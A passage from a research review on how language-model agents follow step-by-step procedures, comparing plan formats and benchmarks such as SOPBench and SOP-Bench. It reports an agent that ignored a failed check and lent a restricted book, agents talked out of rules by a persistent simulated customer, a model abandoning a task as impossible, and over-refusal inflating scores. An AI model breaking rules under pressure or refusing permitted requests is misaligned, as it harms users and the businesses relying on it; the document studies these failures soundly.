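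Length also mattered a lot. Nearly all the correct answers in the jumping lists came within the first 20 or so questions. After that, models went back to questions they had already answered, or wrongly concluded that they had finished. In one run, gpt-oss-20b decided that the task was impossible and wrote "Unable to comply". The experiment suggests that long procedures full of cross-references are risky, but the refund plan has only five main steps, and an agent will usually make one or two jumps.

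Reicin's follow-up thesis at Emory University, *Stress Testing Instruction Following in Large Language Models* (2026), tested prompts meant to reduce these errors. One version asked the model to plan first, another supplied the full order of the questions, and a third had the model write out the order itself before answering. Structured prompts like these raised the share of questions that models attempted from about 21% to about 90%, but accuracy rose only from about 2% to about 22%. The models now reached the end of the list, but most of their answers were still wrong or in the wrong place.

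Models did about 17% better with orders they wrote themselves than with supplied ones in the same format, even though a supplied order contains no mistakes and a model can make errors in writing its own. Reicin suggests that producing the order matters as well as the order itself. One possibility is that a model has to read every arrow to write the list, so it has already connected each question to the next when it starts answering.

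## How to write the steps

Whoever writes a plan usually can't change the model, but can decide what each step contains, how precisely to word it and what format to use. The best evidence on what to put in a step comes from Zeng and colleagues, who used company procedures to compare linear and branching plans and also ran several altered versions of the branching plans.

### Tool names, inputs and outputs

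In the standard version, each step had a number, a name, a description and the name of one tool. One altered version left out the tool name, so the model had to infer the tool from the description. Another kept the tool name and described the step's inputs and outputs as well. For the shop, the three versions of a step might read:

- No tool name: Refund the price.
- Standard: Refund the price, use the `issue_refund` tool.
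- With inputs and outputs: Refund the price, use the `issue_refund` tool. Input: the order number and price from step 2. Output: a confirmation of the payment.

The table gives per-call accuracy for each version.

| Model | No tool name | Standard | With inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 42.8% | 52.7% | 61.1% |
| GPT-4o | 96.7% | 96.3% | 97.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.7% | 49.7% | 60.6% |
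| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.5% | 79.1% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.7% | 81.3% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.9% | 83.3% | 81.5% |

Removing the tool names lowered the scores of five of the six models by 5 to 11 points, with Qwen3-14B losing the most. GPT-4o did just as well without them. Today's leading models can probably infer an obvious tool too, but naming it takes only a few words and makes the plan easier to compare with the trace.

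A tool name can also make up for a mistake elsewhere in the step. In an example plan in the paper's appendix, the descriptions of the first two steps are swapped. The step that fetches company announcements is described as downloading the employee handbook, and vice versa. Both tool names are right, so an agent that goes by them still makes the correct calls.

Describing inputs and outputs helped the three older, weaker models by 5 to 11 points. It made little difference to GPT-4o and none to Qwen3-8B, and Qwen3-14B scored 1.8 points lower. Zeng and colleagues write that the descriptions greatly reduced parameter errors in the weaker models. But most of the largest gain, Qwen2.5-7B's rise from 49.7% to 60.6%, must have come from choosing the right tool more often. Without the descriptions, it chose the wrong tool in nearly half of its calls, and fixing every format and parameter error would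 have raised its score only to 51.4%. Perhaps the descriptions helped it work out which step it had reached.

The scoring could also have missed some of the benefit. When a parameter took free text, such as the body of an email, the test checked only whether the model had filled it in, not what it wrote.

The paper gives no error ranges. If the 1,148 calls were independent, chance could move each score by 1 to 3 points either way. The uncertainty is probably larger, because the calls come from only 200 requests about a few kinds of task. The changes of 5 points or more are probably real, but Qwen3-14B's small loss may not be.

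### Who should write the plan

The same study compared three kinds of plan. The first was a user's rough draft, which gave only the basic order of the steps and left some out. For the second, GPT-4o corrected and completed the draft and assigned a tool to each step. Experts wrote the third.

| Model | Rough draft | Draft improved by GPT-4o | Expert plan | Expert plan minus improved draft (points) |
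|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 42.6% | 52.9% | 52.7% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4o | 71.2% | 90.9% | 96.3% | +5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.6% | 50.4% | 49.7% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.7% | 82.3% | 79.1% | −3.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.4% | 73.8% | 81.3% | +7.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.9% | 76.7% | 83.3% | +6.6 |

Even with the rough draft, GPT-4o scored 71.2% per call, far above the 41.1% it scored with no plan. But if errors are independent, only about 14% of whole runs with the rough draft would be free of errors, compared with about 58% with the improved draft and about 80% with the expert plan.

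The expert plan beat the improved draft by 5 to 8 points for GPT-4o and the two Qwen3 models, while the other three models did about as well or better with the improved draft. Part of the experts' lead came from the scoring, because the correct answers were produced by GPT-4o following the expert plans, so an improved draft that took a different but workable route would have lost points. Zeng and colleagues still recommend that an expert review the model's version, which seems sensible for any plan used to pay out money.

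The instructions given to the model that improves a draft also work as a short style guide for human authors. Each step uses exactly one tool, which must be on the list of available tools. Each branch condition gets its own line, and the step that ends the procedure is explicitly marked. The tool names probably contributed little to GPT-4o's own 20-point gain over the rough draft, since it hardly needed them in the other experiment. Filling in the missing steps seems a more likely cause.

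Other studies disagree about whether a model can write a good plan without an expert. In one test, *SkillsBench* had an agent write its own skills for a task and gave them to a fresh agent. The fresh agent's pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills, while curated skills raised them by 18.2 to 24.8 points. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) found that generated skills often beat handcrafted ones, though its models answered once, without tools. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), the researchers' own system scored 85.2% with skills it had created and 81.2% with human-written ones, but the coding agents Claude Code and Codex did slightly better with the human-written ones.

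The results may depend on what material the writer starts with. GPT-4o had a user's draft and a list of tools when it improved the company's plans. *Learning by Doing* (2026), which describes a system built by the company Zep, had a strong model solve each task first, then turned the records of its verified runs into skills. With those skills, weaker models passed more often, mostly on tasks the strong model had solved. An agent that writes a skill from its own general knowledge may add little that the next agent doesn't already know, and can add mistakes. The shop's refund policy isn't general knowledge, so someone who knows it has to supply at least a draft.

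### Text, pseudocode or flowchart

The same procedure can be written as ordinary sentences, pseudocode (a sketch of a computer program) or a flowchart. Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared all three in *FlowBench*, using 51 kinds of task, such as booking a flight or paying a gas bill. They wrote each procedure as text, had GPT-4 convert it to the other formats, and had people check that the content stayed the same. The flowcharts were in Mermaid, a text notation for diagrams, so the models read labelled arrows between steps, not a picture.

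The researchers tested agents on single turns, giving them the correct conversation up to that point, and on whole conversations with a simulated user. For single turns, the table shows the F1 score for tool calls, which falls if the agent makes wrong calls or leaves out needed ones. For whole conversations, it shows the share in which GPT-4 Turbo judged that the agent had achieved all the user's goals.

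| Test and model | No procedure | Text | Pseudocode | Flowchart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single turns, GPT-4o | 66.3 | 69.1 | 69.0 | 75.5 |
| Single turns, GPT-4 Turbo | 59.1 | 62.9 | 67.0 | 73.6 |
| Single turns, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.0 | 59.8 | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| Conversations, GPT-4o | 35.1% | 41.7% | 43.2% | 42.7% |
| Conversations, GPT-4 Turbo | 31.9% | 41.5% | 37.8% | 40.6% |
| Conversations, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29.8% | 37.0% | 31.3% | 34.9% |

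Flowcharts were clearly ahead on single turns, but not in whole conversations. The researchers ran the tests with one procedure in the prompt, then again with the procedures for several tasks at once. Across both versions, plain text had the highest success rate in four of six comparisons, and its rate was always within 2.6 points of the flowchart's. The single-procedure test had at most 335 conversations per model, so each rate is uncertain by about 5 points or more either way, which is too much to rank the formats.

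GPT-4 Turbo also classified its own failures by cause. Missing steps caused more than half of the failures in every format. Steps in the wrong order made up 3.3% of failures with text and 0.9% with flowcharts, while wrong transitions, which include misjudged conditions, made up 2.2% and 3.9%. Giving GPT-4 Turbo all three formats together raised its success rate to 45.3%, but this requires keeping three versions of every procedure consistent.

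### Formats for web agents

Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026), in *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, tested newer models on websites. A planner wrote one plan from the task and a screenshot, and an executor had up to 30 actions to carry it out. The plan was a numbered list, an unordered checklist of requirements, pseudocode or a narrative paragraph. The researchers tested all nine planner-executor pairings of three models, with five runs per task. They chose 158 tasks that agents without a separate planner had failed in all 25 attempts.

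The table gives each executor's success rate, averaged over the three planners.

| Executor | Numbered list | Checklist | Pseudocode | Narrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.3% | 1.4% | 1.8% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 1.6% | 2.8% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.2% | 4.1% | 3.5% | 4.7% |

Zambrano and colleagues conclude that different models benefit from different formats, with narratives suiting GPT-4.1 mini and checklists suiting Qwen. The evidence is thin because nearly every run failed. When GPT-4.1 mini was both planner and executor, it solved eight tasks at least once with numbered lists and the same number with narratives. Narratives looked better because the model repeated its successes more often with them, succeeding in 30 of 790 runs compared with 17 for numbered lists. The published standard errors, mostly between 0.4 and 0.8 percentage points, are consistent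 with treating all 790 runs as independent. The real uncertainty is larger because each task was run five times, and runs of the same task are not independent.

The planner also wrote a new plan for each format, so the content could change as well as the format. Each format had its own instructions, and only the pseudocode instructions included a request to consider obstacles the executor might meet. *FlowBench* avoided this problem by converting the same procedure into every format.

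In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) compared plans written in ordinary language with plans written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal language from 1998. In their version of PDDL, a plan to find the cheapest red T-shirt has three steps: `(search "red t-shirt")`, `(filter_by_price "low")` and `(select_top_result)`. A separate file lists each action's preconditions, which must hold before it starts, and its effects, which must hold afterwards.

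GPT-5 nano wrote plans for 104 tasks on live websites, averaging 4.4 steps in PDDL and 5.5 in ordinary language. Of the PDDL steps, 15% had no counterpart in a human plan, compared with 29% of the ordinary-language steps. The agent also carried out the PDDL plans more successfully than the ordinary-language plans, and almost as well as the human ones. But even with a human plan it completed only 36.4% of the tasks, so the main obstacle was operating the websites.

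This result doesn't show that formal notation is easier to follow. The executor and the model that judged whether each step was complete received the file of preconditions and effects only with PDDL plans. An author could write the same information in ordinary language, for example "before issuing a refund, make sure that `find_order` has returned an order". With 104 tasks, a success rate of 36% is also uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way. Similarity to a human plan isn't a reliable sign of quality. When Aghzal and colleagues let the agent revise its plan after a failed attempt, the new plans matched the human ones less closely but worked better.

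More structure can coincide with worse results. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) tested several versions of the same skills on 40 tasks, with three runs each. A small model passed 42.5% of runs with the original skill, 37.5% with a plain-text rewrite, 29.2% with a structured rewrite and 26.7% with no skill. The 95% intervals for the original and the structured rewrite overlap (30.8–54.2% and 17.5–41.7%). A larger model also did worse with the structured rewrite, at 55.8% compared with 64.2%.

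None of these studies gives the shop a good reason to replace a clear numbered list with code or a diagram. The shop can choose the format that the staff who know the refund policy can read and correct. A plan that a program will execute has stricter requirements.

### How precise a step should be

Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching*, tested what happens when a few steps in a plan are vague. They rewrote 10.5% of the steps that called for a tool, for example changing "Search for files matching pattern" to "Find relevant files". GPT-OSS-120B then carried out the plans for 100 requests, choosing from 436 tools.

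| Method | Original plans | Vaguer plans |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 69.0 ± 2.0% | 65.0 ± 5.0% |
| Majority vote over ten runs | 69.3 ± 1.3% | 65.3 ± 0.7% |
| Search | 79.7 ± 0.7% | 72.0 ± 2.0% |

The vaguer wording probably did some harm, since all three scores fell and the error ranges don't overlap for two of the methods. They do overlap for the ordinary step-by-step agent, so its 4-point drop could be chance. The effect may look small because the rewriting affected few steps. If the researchers spread the changes evenly, a plan with five tool calls had about a 43% chance of containing a vague one. The agent could also read the original request, which may have made up for some of the lost detail.

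The search method lost the most but still had the highest score. It samples ten choices of tool at each step and takes the most common one. If the final result is wrong, it goes back to the steps where the samples disagreed most and tries the alternatives. The shop couldn't use this method on live refunds, because the shop has no correct answers to check results against and can't take back a payment.

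The rewriting made actions vague, not conditions. Studies of unclear task instructions are closer to the problem of vague conditions, although they didn't test step-by-step plans. *AM-Bench* (2026) left out a restriction or made it ambiguous, but always gave the agent access to the restricted tools. Agents exposed sensitive data in none of 99 runs with full instructions, in 56 of 99 with an ambiguous restriction and in 98 of 99 with no restriction. Without the restriction, an agent can hardly know that it is doing anything wrong. The 56 runs are more worrying for a plan's author, who may think an ambiguous restriction is enough. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that agents succeeded more consistently over repeated runs when the instructions stated exactly what counted as success.

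Steps can be precise without being long. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that in an earlier version of *SkillsBench*, moderately long, focused skills raised pass rates by 18.8 points, while exhaustive ones lowered them by 2.9. The tasks with exhaustive skills may have differed in other ways, so length may not have caused the drop.

Details can also do harm when the author has to guess them. On easy web tasks, Zambrano and colleagues saw executors fail because the plan told them to look for exact words or sections when a more flexible search would have worked. Aghzal and colleagues found that splitting a human step into smaller ones often made it workable for the agent, but splitting an already compact step could make it harder to carry out. The shop can be exact about its own tools and refund rules, but it would have to guess how a customer will describe a package.

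### A refund step, rewritten

Suppose that branch 3a of the shop's plan, for orders that arrived within the last 30 days, contained only this line:

- 3a. If the package is in good condition, refund the customer. If not, give a partial refund.

An agent has to guess what "good condition" means, how to find out, how much to pay and what to do if the customer's answer is unclear. A more explicit version would be:

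- 3a. Ask the customer, "Have you opened the package?" Then follow one of these branches:
  - 3a-1. If the customer has not opened it, refund 100% of the price with `issue_refund`. Go to step 4.
  - 3a-2. If the customer has opened it, even without using the item, refund 80% of the price with `issue_refund`. Go to step 4.
  - 3a-3. Otherwise, don't issue a refund yet. Ask the question once more and return to 3a-1 or 3a-2 if the answer is now clear. If it is still unclear, send the case to the returns team with `send_email` and stop.
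- For `issue_refund`, use the order number and price that `find_order` returned in step 2.

The "otherwise" branch covers unclear replies such as "I haven't used it". The date test in step 3 needs a similar branch for orders still in the post.

Jumps between steps also need checking. In *FlowBench*'s text version of the flight-booking procedure, a customer who wants to book another flight returns to the step that asks for a name and ID number, which skips the steps where the customer picks a flight and the agent checks that it is available.

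| Change | Basis |
|---|---|
| Name the tool in each branch | Evidence: removing tool names hurt five of the six models that Zeng and colleagues tested |
| Give the source of the order number and price | Mixed evidence: similar descriptions helped weaker models but not the Qwen3 models |
| Replace "good condition" with a question about opening the package | Mostly judgement, with indirect support from *AM-Bench* and *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* |
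| State the percentages | Judgement: the agent can't apply a rate that the plan doesn't give |
| Put each branch on its own line | Judgement: Zeng and colleagues required it but didn't test it separately |
| Say where each branch leads | Judgement |
| Add an "otherwise" branch with a limit on repeated questions | Judgement: nobody appears to have tested this on its own |

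## Following procedures with tools and live users

A test like *SOP-Maze*, in which the model gives a single written answer, can't show how a wrong branch affects later steps. Two similarly named benchmarks let the agent take actions. SOPBench, from the University of California, Santa Barbara, covers customer service, while SOP-Bench, from Amazon, covers industrial procedures such as inspecting aircraft and classifying dangerous goods. They also score agents differently.

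### Service rules as prerequisites

SOPBench first appeared in March 2025 as *AgentOrca*, for which Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote rules for a bank, a library, a health insurer, an online market and a motor-vehicle office. Each rule is a prerequisite for some action, and they linked it to the tools that can check it. Before a bank transfer, for example, both accounts must exist, the customer must have logged in and given an extra password, and the balance must cover the amount. Some checks have prerequisites too. The agent can't look up a balance until the customer has logged in.

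The researchers created test cases by switching individual conditions between true and false and having GPT-4o write a customer request and a database to match. If the balance is too low, for example, the agent should refuse the request, so an agent that always tries to help will fail many cases.

The agent reads the rules in ordinary language, and its tools don't enforce them. A second system with the same tools and database has the rules written in code, and its results show what should have happened. The agent passes a case only if it breaks no rule, leaves the database in the right state and makes the required checks before it acts, so an agent that skips the checks and guesses correctly still fails.

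The table gives pass rates for the 663 tasks. In the last column, the agent received only the tools and rules relevant to the request.

| Model | Health insurance | All five services | All five, relevant tools and rules only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.2% | 49.2% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.2% | 43.7% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23.1% | 41.6% | 68.2% |
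| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18.5% | 39.4% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.5% | 32.0% | 67.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.4% | 31.1% | 52.8% |

GPT-4o did much better than the weaker models with the full set of rules, but most of its lead disappeared when the researchers removed the irrelevant ones. The weaker models could often apply the rules for a request once someone had picked them out. The researchers removed tools along with the rules, so the experiment can't show which caused more of the difficulty.

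Li and colleagues tested reasoning models only on the health insurance tasks, because of the cost. OpenAI's o1 passed 91.5% of them and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking passed 83.1%. DeepSeek-R1 passed only 54.7%, perhaps because it often reasoned at length without writing its action in the required format.

*SOPBench* (2025), an enlarged version that the same group released in June, has seven services, 167 tools and more than 900 cases. The results for 18 models were similar to those from the earlier version. The reasoning model o4-mini did best, and other strong models passed 30% to 50% of the cases.

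### A loan that should have been refused

One failed case from the library shows how a wrong branch happens. A customer can borrow a book only if all of these conditions hold:

- The customer has logged in.
- The book is available.
- The customer doesn't already have it.
- The customer hasn't reached the borrowing limit.
- The book is unrestricted, or the customer has a valid membership.

A customer with the username "pepperoni" asks to borrow *Beloved*. In the database, the book is restricted and the customer has no membership, so the agent should refuse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the following:

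1. It logged the customer in. The tool returned "True".
2. It checked whether the book was available. The tool returned "True".
3. It checked whether the book was restricted. The tool returned "True", so the loan now depended on the customer's membership.
4. It wrote that it would borrow the book because the book was available, and called `borrow_book`. It never looked up the membership.
5. It looked up the return date and told the customer to bring the book back by 24 October 2024 to avoid late fees.

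The agent ran the right check and got the correct result, then acted as if the result made no difference. It may have read "True" as permission, because "True" was favorable in the first two checks and unfavorable only in the third. A tool that returned "restricted to members" would be harder to misread, though Li and colleagues didn't test that.

After the mistake, nothing in the run looked like an error. `borrow_book` succeeded, the return date was real, and the final message described the database accurately. To find the mistake, someone reading the trace would have to notice a missing call. The database also listed only one copy, so the next member to ask for the book might not have been able to borrow it.

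In another run, the same customer asked the same model for the same book in slightly different words. This time, the agent looked up the membership, found none and refused. It didn't check the customer's existing loans in either run, but it passed the second case because one failed condition is enough for a refusal.

Across all the tasks, agents most often failed by skipping required checks or doing them in the wrong order. The next most common failure was misjudging whether an action was allowed. Badly formed tool calls were rare. All the models except GPT-4o did worse as the number of conditions grew.

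### When the user pushes back

In the standard test, customers state their request, supply their details and don't argue. Li and colleagues also tested three models on health insurance with GPT-4o playing a customer who kept trying to persuade the agent to break the rules.

| Model | Ordinary request | Persistent customer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.7% | 53.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.2% | 25.6% |
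| GPT-4o mini | 28.0% | 17.1% |

Claude's pass rate halved, and the other two models' rates fell by more than a third. The ordinary scores differ from those in the earlier table, apparently because this test used a subset of the tasks. The percentages are consistent with about 82 of the 130 tasks.

Persuasion may not account for the whole drop, because the persistent customer took part in a conversation while the ordinary request came without one. A longer exchange gives an agent more chances to lose track of the procedure. A polite customer who asked just as many questions would have made a better comparison. All three models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of how easily a customer could talk a current model out of a rule.

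A customer at the shop may not need to argue to get a full refund. The agent has only the customer's word that the package is sealed, so a customer who lies can get the refund even if the agent follows the plan carefully.

### Industrial procedures

Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2025) released the Amazon benchmark in June 2025. The current version, from Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2026), has 2,411 tasks and 13 procedures, counting the easy and hard versions of one procedure separately. Experts wrote the procedures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refined them and generated the tools and data, and people checked the results. To make the procedures realistic, the team added ambiguous wording, irrelevant details and sometimes tools that the agent didn't need.

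The agent receives a case, calls tools that return stored results, and gives a final decision, with no customer involved. Success depends only on whether that decision is correct, so an agent can skip a required check and still succeed, unlike in SOPBench.

Nandi and colleagues compared two simple agent designs. The function-calling agent uses the model's built-in tool calls for up to 10 rounds. The ReAct agent writes a thought before each action and reads the result before the next thought, for up to 15 rounds. The table shows average success rates over the 13 procedures for the eight Claude models, the only models they tested with both designs.

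| Model | Function calling | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 65.8% | 65.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% | 51.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 68.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 68.2% | 72.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 66.4% | 69.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.4% | 52.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.5% | 63.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.7% | 68.3% |

The paper reports a higher average for function calling (65.9%) than for ReAct (61.1%), but its ReAct average includes three weaker models from other companies. For the eight Claude models alone, the ReAct average is 63.9%. Four of them did better with function calling and the other four with ReAct.

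Nandi and colleagues conclude that newer models aren't necessarily better, and contrast Opus 4's 72.4% with Sonnet 4.5's 63.3%. Opus 4 is also the larger model, so it is fairer to compare versions of the same model. With ReAct, scores still fell by about 4 points from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and 5 points from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. With function calling, neither changed by more than 1.5 points. The researchers used the same agent for every model and didn't tune it, so the decline may reflect a poor fit between the newer models and this ReAct agent.

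Results also vary widely between procedures, which the averages don't show. On aircraft inspection, Opus 4 succeeded in 45% of tasks with function calling and 97% with ReAct. On business background checks, function calling did better, with 43% against 31% for ReAct. A company choosing between the designs would learn more from testing both on a few dozen of its own cases than from either average.

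More branches didn't necessarily lower a model's score. The easy version of a procedure for detecting abuse of a referral scheme has three possible outcomes. The hard version has seven, with 28 steps and 12 decision points. Opus 4 scored 95% on the easy version and 98% on the hard one with function calling, and 97% and 96% with ReAct, but it took 34% to 52% longer on the hard version.

A procedure for annotating video has only eight steps and two decision points, yet its average success rate was 28%, compared with 84% for the hard referral procedure. The video procedure also has the longest text in the benchmark, at 4,492 tokens, and comes with 26 tools.

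### Surplus tools

Annotating a video requires only six of those 26 tools. Nandi and colleagues removed the other 20 without changing the procedure, which isolates the effect of the tools better than the SOPBench experiment did. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate with ReAct rose from 20.8% to 37%. With 168 tasks, a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But the surplus tools were only part of the problem, since the agent still failed nearly two-thirds of the tasks when it had only the tools it needed.

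In the first version of the benchmark, agents with an oversized set of tools called a wrong one nearly every time. Average success rates were 27% for function calling and 48% for ReAct. The models, the agents and some of the tasks have changed since, so the rise to more than 60% doesn't measure progress in the models alone.

The shop could likewise withhold the `issue_refund` tool for orders that are too late to refund, so that the agent couldn't refund them by mistake, whichever branch it took.

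### Finding the rule that applies

An agent following a long instruction document must find the relevant instruction before it can act. *TOD-ProcBench* (Ghazarian, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 55 documents of if-then statements nested up to four levels deep. A language model wrote the documents from an existing set of customer-service conversations between people. The researchers stopped each conversation after a customer's message and asked six models for the relevant statement and the agent's next action.

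The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, found the right statement 82.7% of the time but gave both the right statement and the right action only 39.5% of the time. When it found the right statement, it therefore chose the right action in just under half of cases.

Part of that loss probably comes from the scoring. Only the next step in the original workflow counted as correct, although the 30 possible actions overlap and an agent can often ask for a name before or after an order number. The test also used all 1,004 conversations, even though human annotators had judged the generated instructions accurate for only 82% of them.

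Flattening the nested rules into single-level statements didn't help consistently. Some models did best with nested rules, and others with flattened rules or a structured data format, much as in other comparisons of plan formats.

### Recognising and writing a compliant reply

Ghazarian and colleagues also tested whether models can detect replies that break a rule. They changed a number in the instructions, replaced an action or swapped the actions of two branches, then had a model write a reply that followed the altered version. In one case, orders could take up to seven days under the original instructions, but the model wrote a reply asking the customer to wait 11. Half of the 3,964 examples were violations made this way, and the rest were human-written replies from the original conversations.

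Guessing would give 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 76.1% when given the relevant part of the instructions and 73.0% when it had to work out which instruction the reply matched. The other models scored between 68% and 73% when given the relevant part.

Rules about membership levels show why this is difficult. In one document, Gold and Silver members can have a mistaken fee removed, but guests can't. An older automatic scorer gave 0.85 to a reply that correctly refused a guest, and 0.86 and 0.88 to two replies that promised to remove the fee. All three replies fit the topic and the point in the conversation, and the two promises were wrong only because the customer was a guest.

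When models wrote their own replies, the scores were much higher. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the newer of two Claude 3.5 Sonnet versions both complied about 95% of the time. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also judged the replies, including its own, and it had misjudged about a quarter of the examples in the previous test, so the 95% is best treated as a rough sign that the replies were plausible. The low scores are no more reliable. Llama 3.3 70B got 14.4%, and Ghazarian and colleagues attribute very low rates like this to replies in the wrong format.

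### Conditions in real agents' instructions

*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares how well models follow conditional instructions and other kinds. It combines the system prompts of 50 real agents, 40 from public code and 10 from industry, with user requests to make 707 instructions. The average instruction has 1,723 words and about 12 requirements. Some requirements are plain, some apply only under a condition, and some appear only as examples for the model to imitate. The model writes one response rather than carrying out a whole task.

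The table shows how often five of the 15 models met each kind of requirement. Conditional requirements counted only when their condition held.

| Model | Plain | Conditional | Shown by example |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.8% | 37.5% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 35.1% | 80.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.3% | 36.9% | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.1% | 41.4% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 84.5% |

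All 15 models did worst on conditional requirements, usually scoring 15 to 23 points lower than on plain ones. The scores don't show whether models misjudged the condition or failed to act on it. The conditional requirements may also have been harder in other ways, since they came from different sentences about different things. When Zeng and colleagues gave models the same tasks with and without branches, they found much smaller losses.

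Given the high scores for examples, the shop could easily add to its plan a sample conversation in which a customer has opened the package and receives 80%. That this would help is a guess, because Qi and colleagues didn't rewrite conditions as examples. An agent might also copy the sample too closely and give everyone 80%.

No model met all the requirements in more than 27.2% of the instructions. That is low, but much higher than if failures were spread evenly. A model that independently met each requirement 60% of the time would meet six in a row less than 5% of the time. Failures must therefore cluster in certain instructions, so a company might find that most of its agent's errors come from a few difficult prompts.

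### How close these tests are to being solved

SOPBench is the closest benchmark to this setting. *Compile, Then Page* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, July 2026) tested newer models on 125 of SOPBench's bank tasks. With the original rules in the prompt, Qwen3.7-Plus passed 85.6% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a low-cost model, passed 70.4%. Rewriting the rules as pseudocode, with instructions for checking each one, raised DeepSeek's score to 86.4%. With rewritten rules, DeepSeek also passed 88.2% of 819 tasks across all seven services. The study didn't include any of the leading commercial models of 2026, which would probably do better still.

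Nearly all of DeepSeek's improvement on the bank tasks came from refusals. It correctly handled 68.6% of the requests it should have refused with the original rules, and 93.0% with the rewritten ones. Its score on requests it should have carried out fell from 74.4% to 71.8%. A single pass rate doesn't show this difference. It can also overrate an agent that refuses too often, because 86 of the 125 tasks call for a refusal, and an agent that refused every request would leave the right final database in 69% of the tasks.

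The software around the model also affects its score. Qwen2.5-7B scored 5.2% on the benchmark's official leaderboard, but passed 65.6% of the bank tasks in Yu and colleagues' setup with the same official rules. The two scores cover different sets of tasks, but that could explain little of the 60-point gap. One of the best models on the official leaderboard scored slightly lower in the new setup, so the new software wasn't simply more lenient.

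Some of the remaining failures are caused by faults in the benchmark. Yu and colleagues left out nine bank tasks, covering three kinds of request, that no earlier agent had passed. For two of the three kinds, they confirmed that faults in the simulated bank caused the failures. An agent can't score 100% on a test with such faults, and training a model on it would reward the wrong behaviour.

On six of the Amazon benchmark's 13 procedures, the best combination of model and agent succeeded in at least 95% of tasks, but on three others (content flagging, video annotation and business checks) no combination got above 60%. The newest model in these results is Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, so current models may do better. But some of the difficulty comes from ambiguity the researchers added on purpose, and a better model can't always work out what a procedure's author meant.

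Models from 2025 also failed many of the airline tasks in *τ-bench*. o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet share the top score of 56% on Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard, ahead of the later Claude Opus 4.1. The published results for *TOD-ProcBench* and *AGENTIF* are about as old, and their scores depend partly on model judges, so a new run would need better judges as well as newer models.

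## When the plan conflicts with the model's own way of working

Models are trained on many examples of fixing software, so they already have a way of doing it when someone gives them a plan. If the plan differs, the agent may follow the plan, keep to its habit or mix the two. A shop's private refund rules don't create this problem, because the model has never seen them and has no habits that could conflict with them.

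Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Evaluating Plan Compliance in Autonomous Programming Agents* by changing one plan in several ways and watching what agents did. The paper is another version of *From Plan to Action*, with 16,991 runs instead of 21,120.

### Eight versions of one plan

Four models each tried to fix 500 real software faults from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark under each of eight plans. All of them worked through the same program, SWE-agent. The standard plan has four phases: navigation, reproduction, patch and validation. The table shows how each change to this plan affected the number of faults fixed.

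| Version | Effect on faults fixed |
|---|---|
| No plan | Small drops for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, large ones for DeepSeek-V3 and especially DeepSeek-R1 |
| No reproduction phase | Drops for all four models, the largest for DeepSeek-R1 |
| No validation phase | Large drop for GPT-5 mini, slight drop for DeepSeek-V3, very low success for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Existing tests at the start and end | Little change for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, larger drop for DeepSeek-V3, very low success for DeepSeek-R1 |
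| Summary of changes at the end | Little change, except for a large drop for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Patch before reproduction | Moderate drops for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small; DeepSeek-V3 went from 191 to 196 of 500 |
| Standard plan repeated every five steps | Gains for all four models |

### Habits from training

With no plan, the agents received only the description of the fault and an instruction to fix it. Devstral-small still went through all four phases in most runs, usually in the standard order. GPT-5 mini did much the same but often skipped reproducing the fault. The two DeepSeek models mostly found the code, patched it and stopped.

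Liu and colleagues attribute these differences to training, but their experiment couldn't test that. Another experiment shows that training can create such a habit. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026) trained a model on records of runs in which one agent handed work to others, then gave it tasks with no instructions about delegating. The model successfully delegated in 1 of 110 runs before this training, in 48 after one round, and in 87 after two.

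Agents that succeed about equally often can also work in different ways. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) compared 60 pairs of coding agents with closely matched success rates. Every pair differed on at least two of six measures of how they worked, such as the number of actions or how often they ran tests. Large differences sometimes remained even on tasks that both agents solved in all five attempts. If a company switches to a model with the same benchmark score, the new model may therefore skip different steps.

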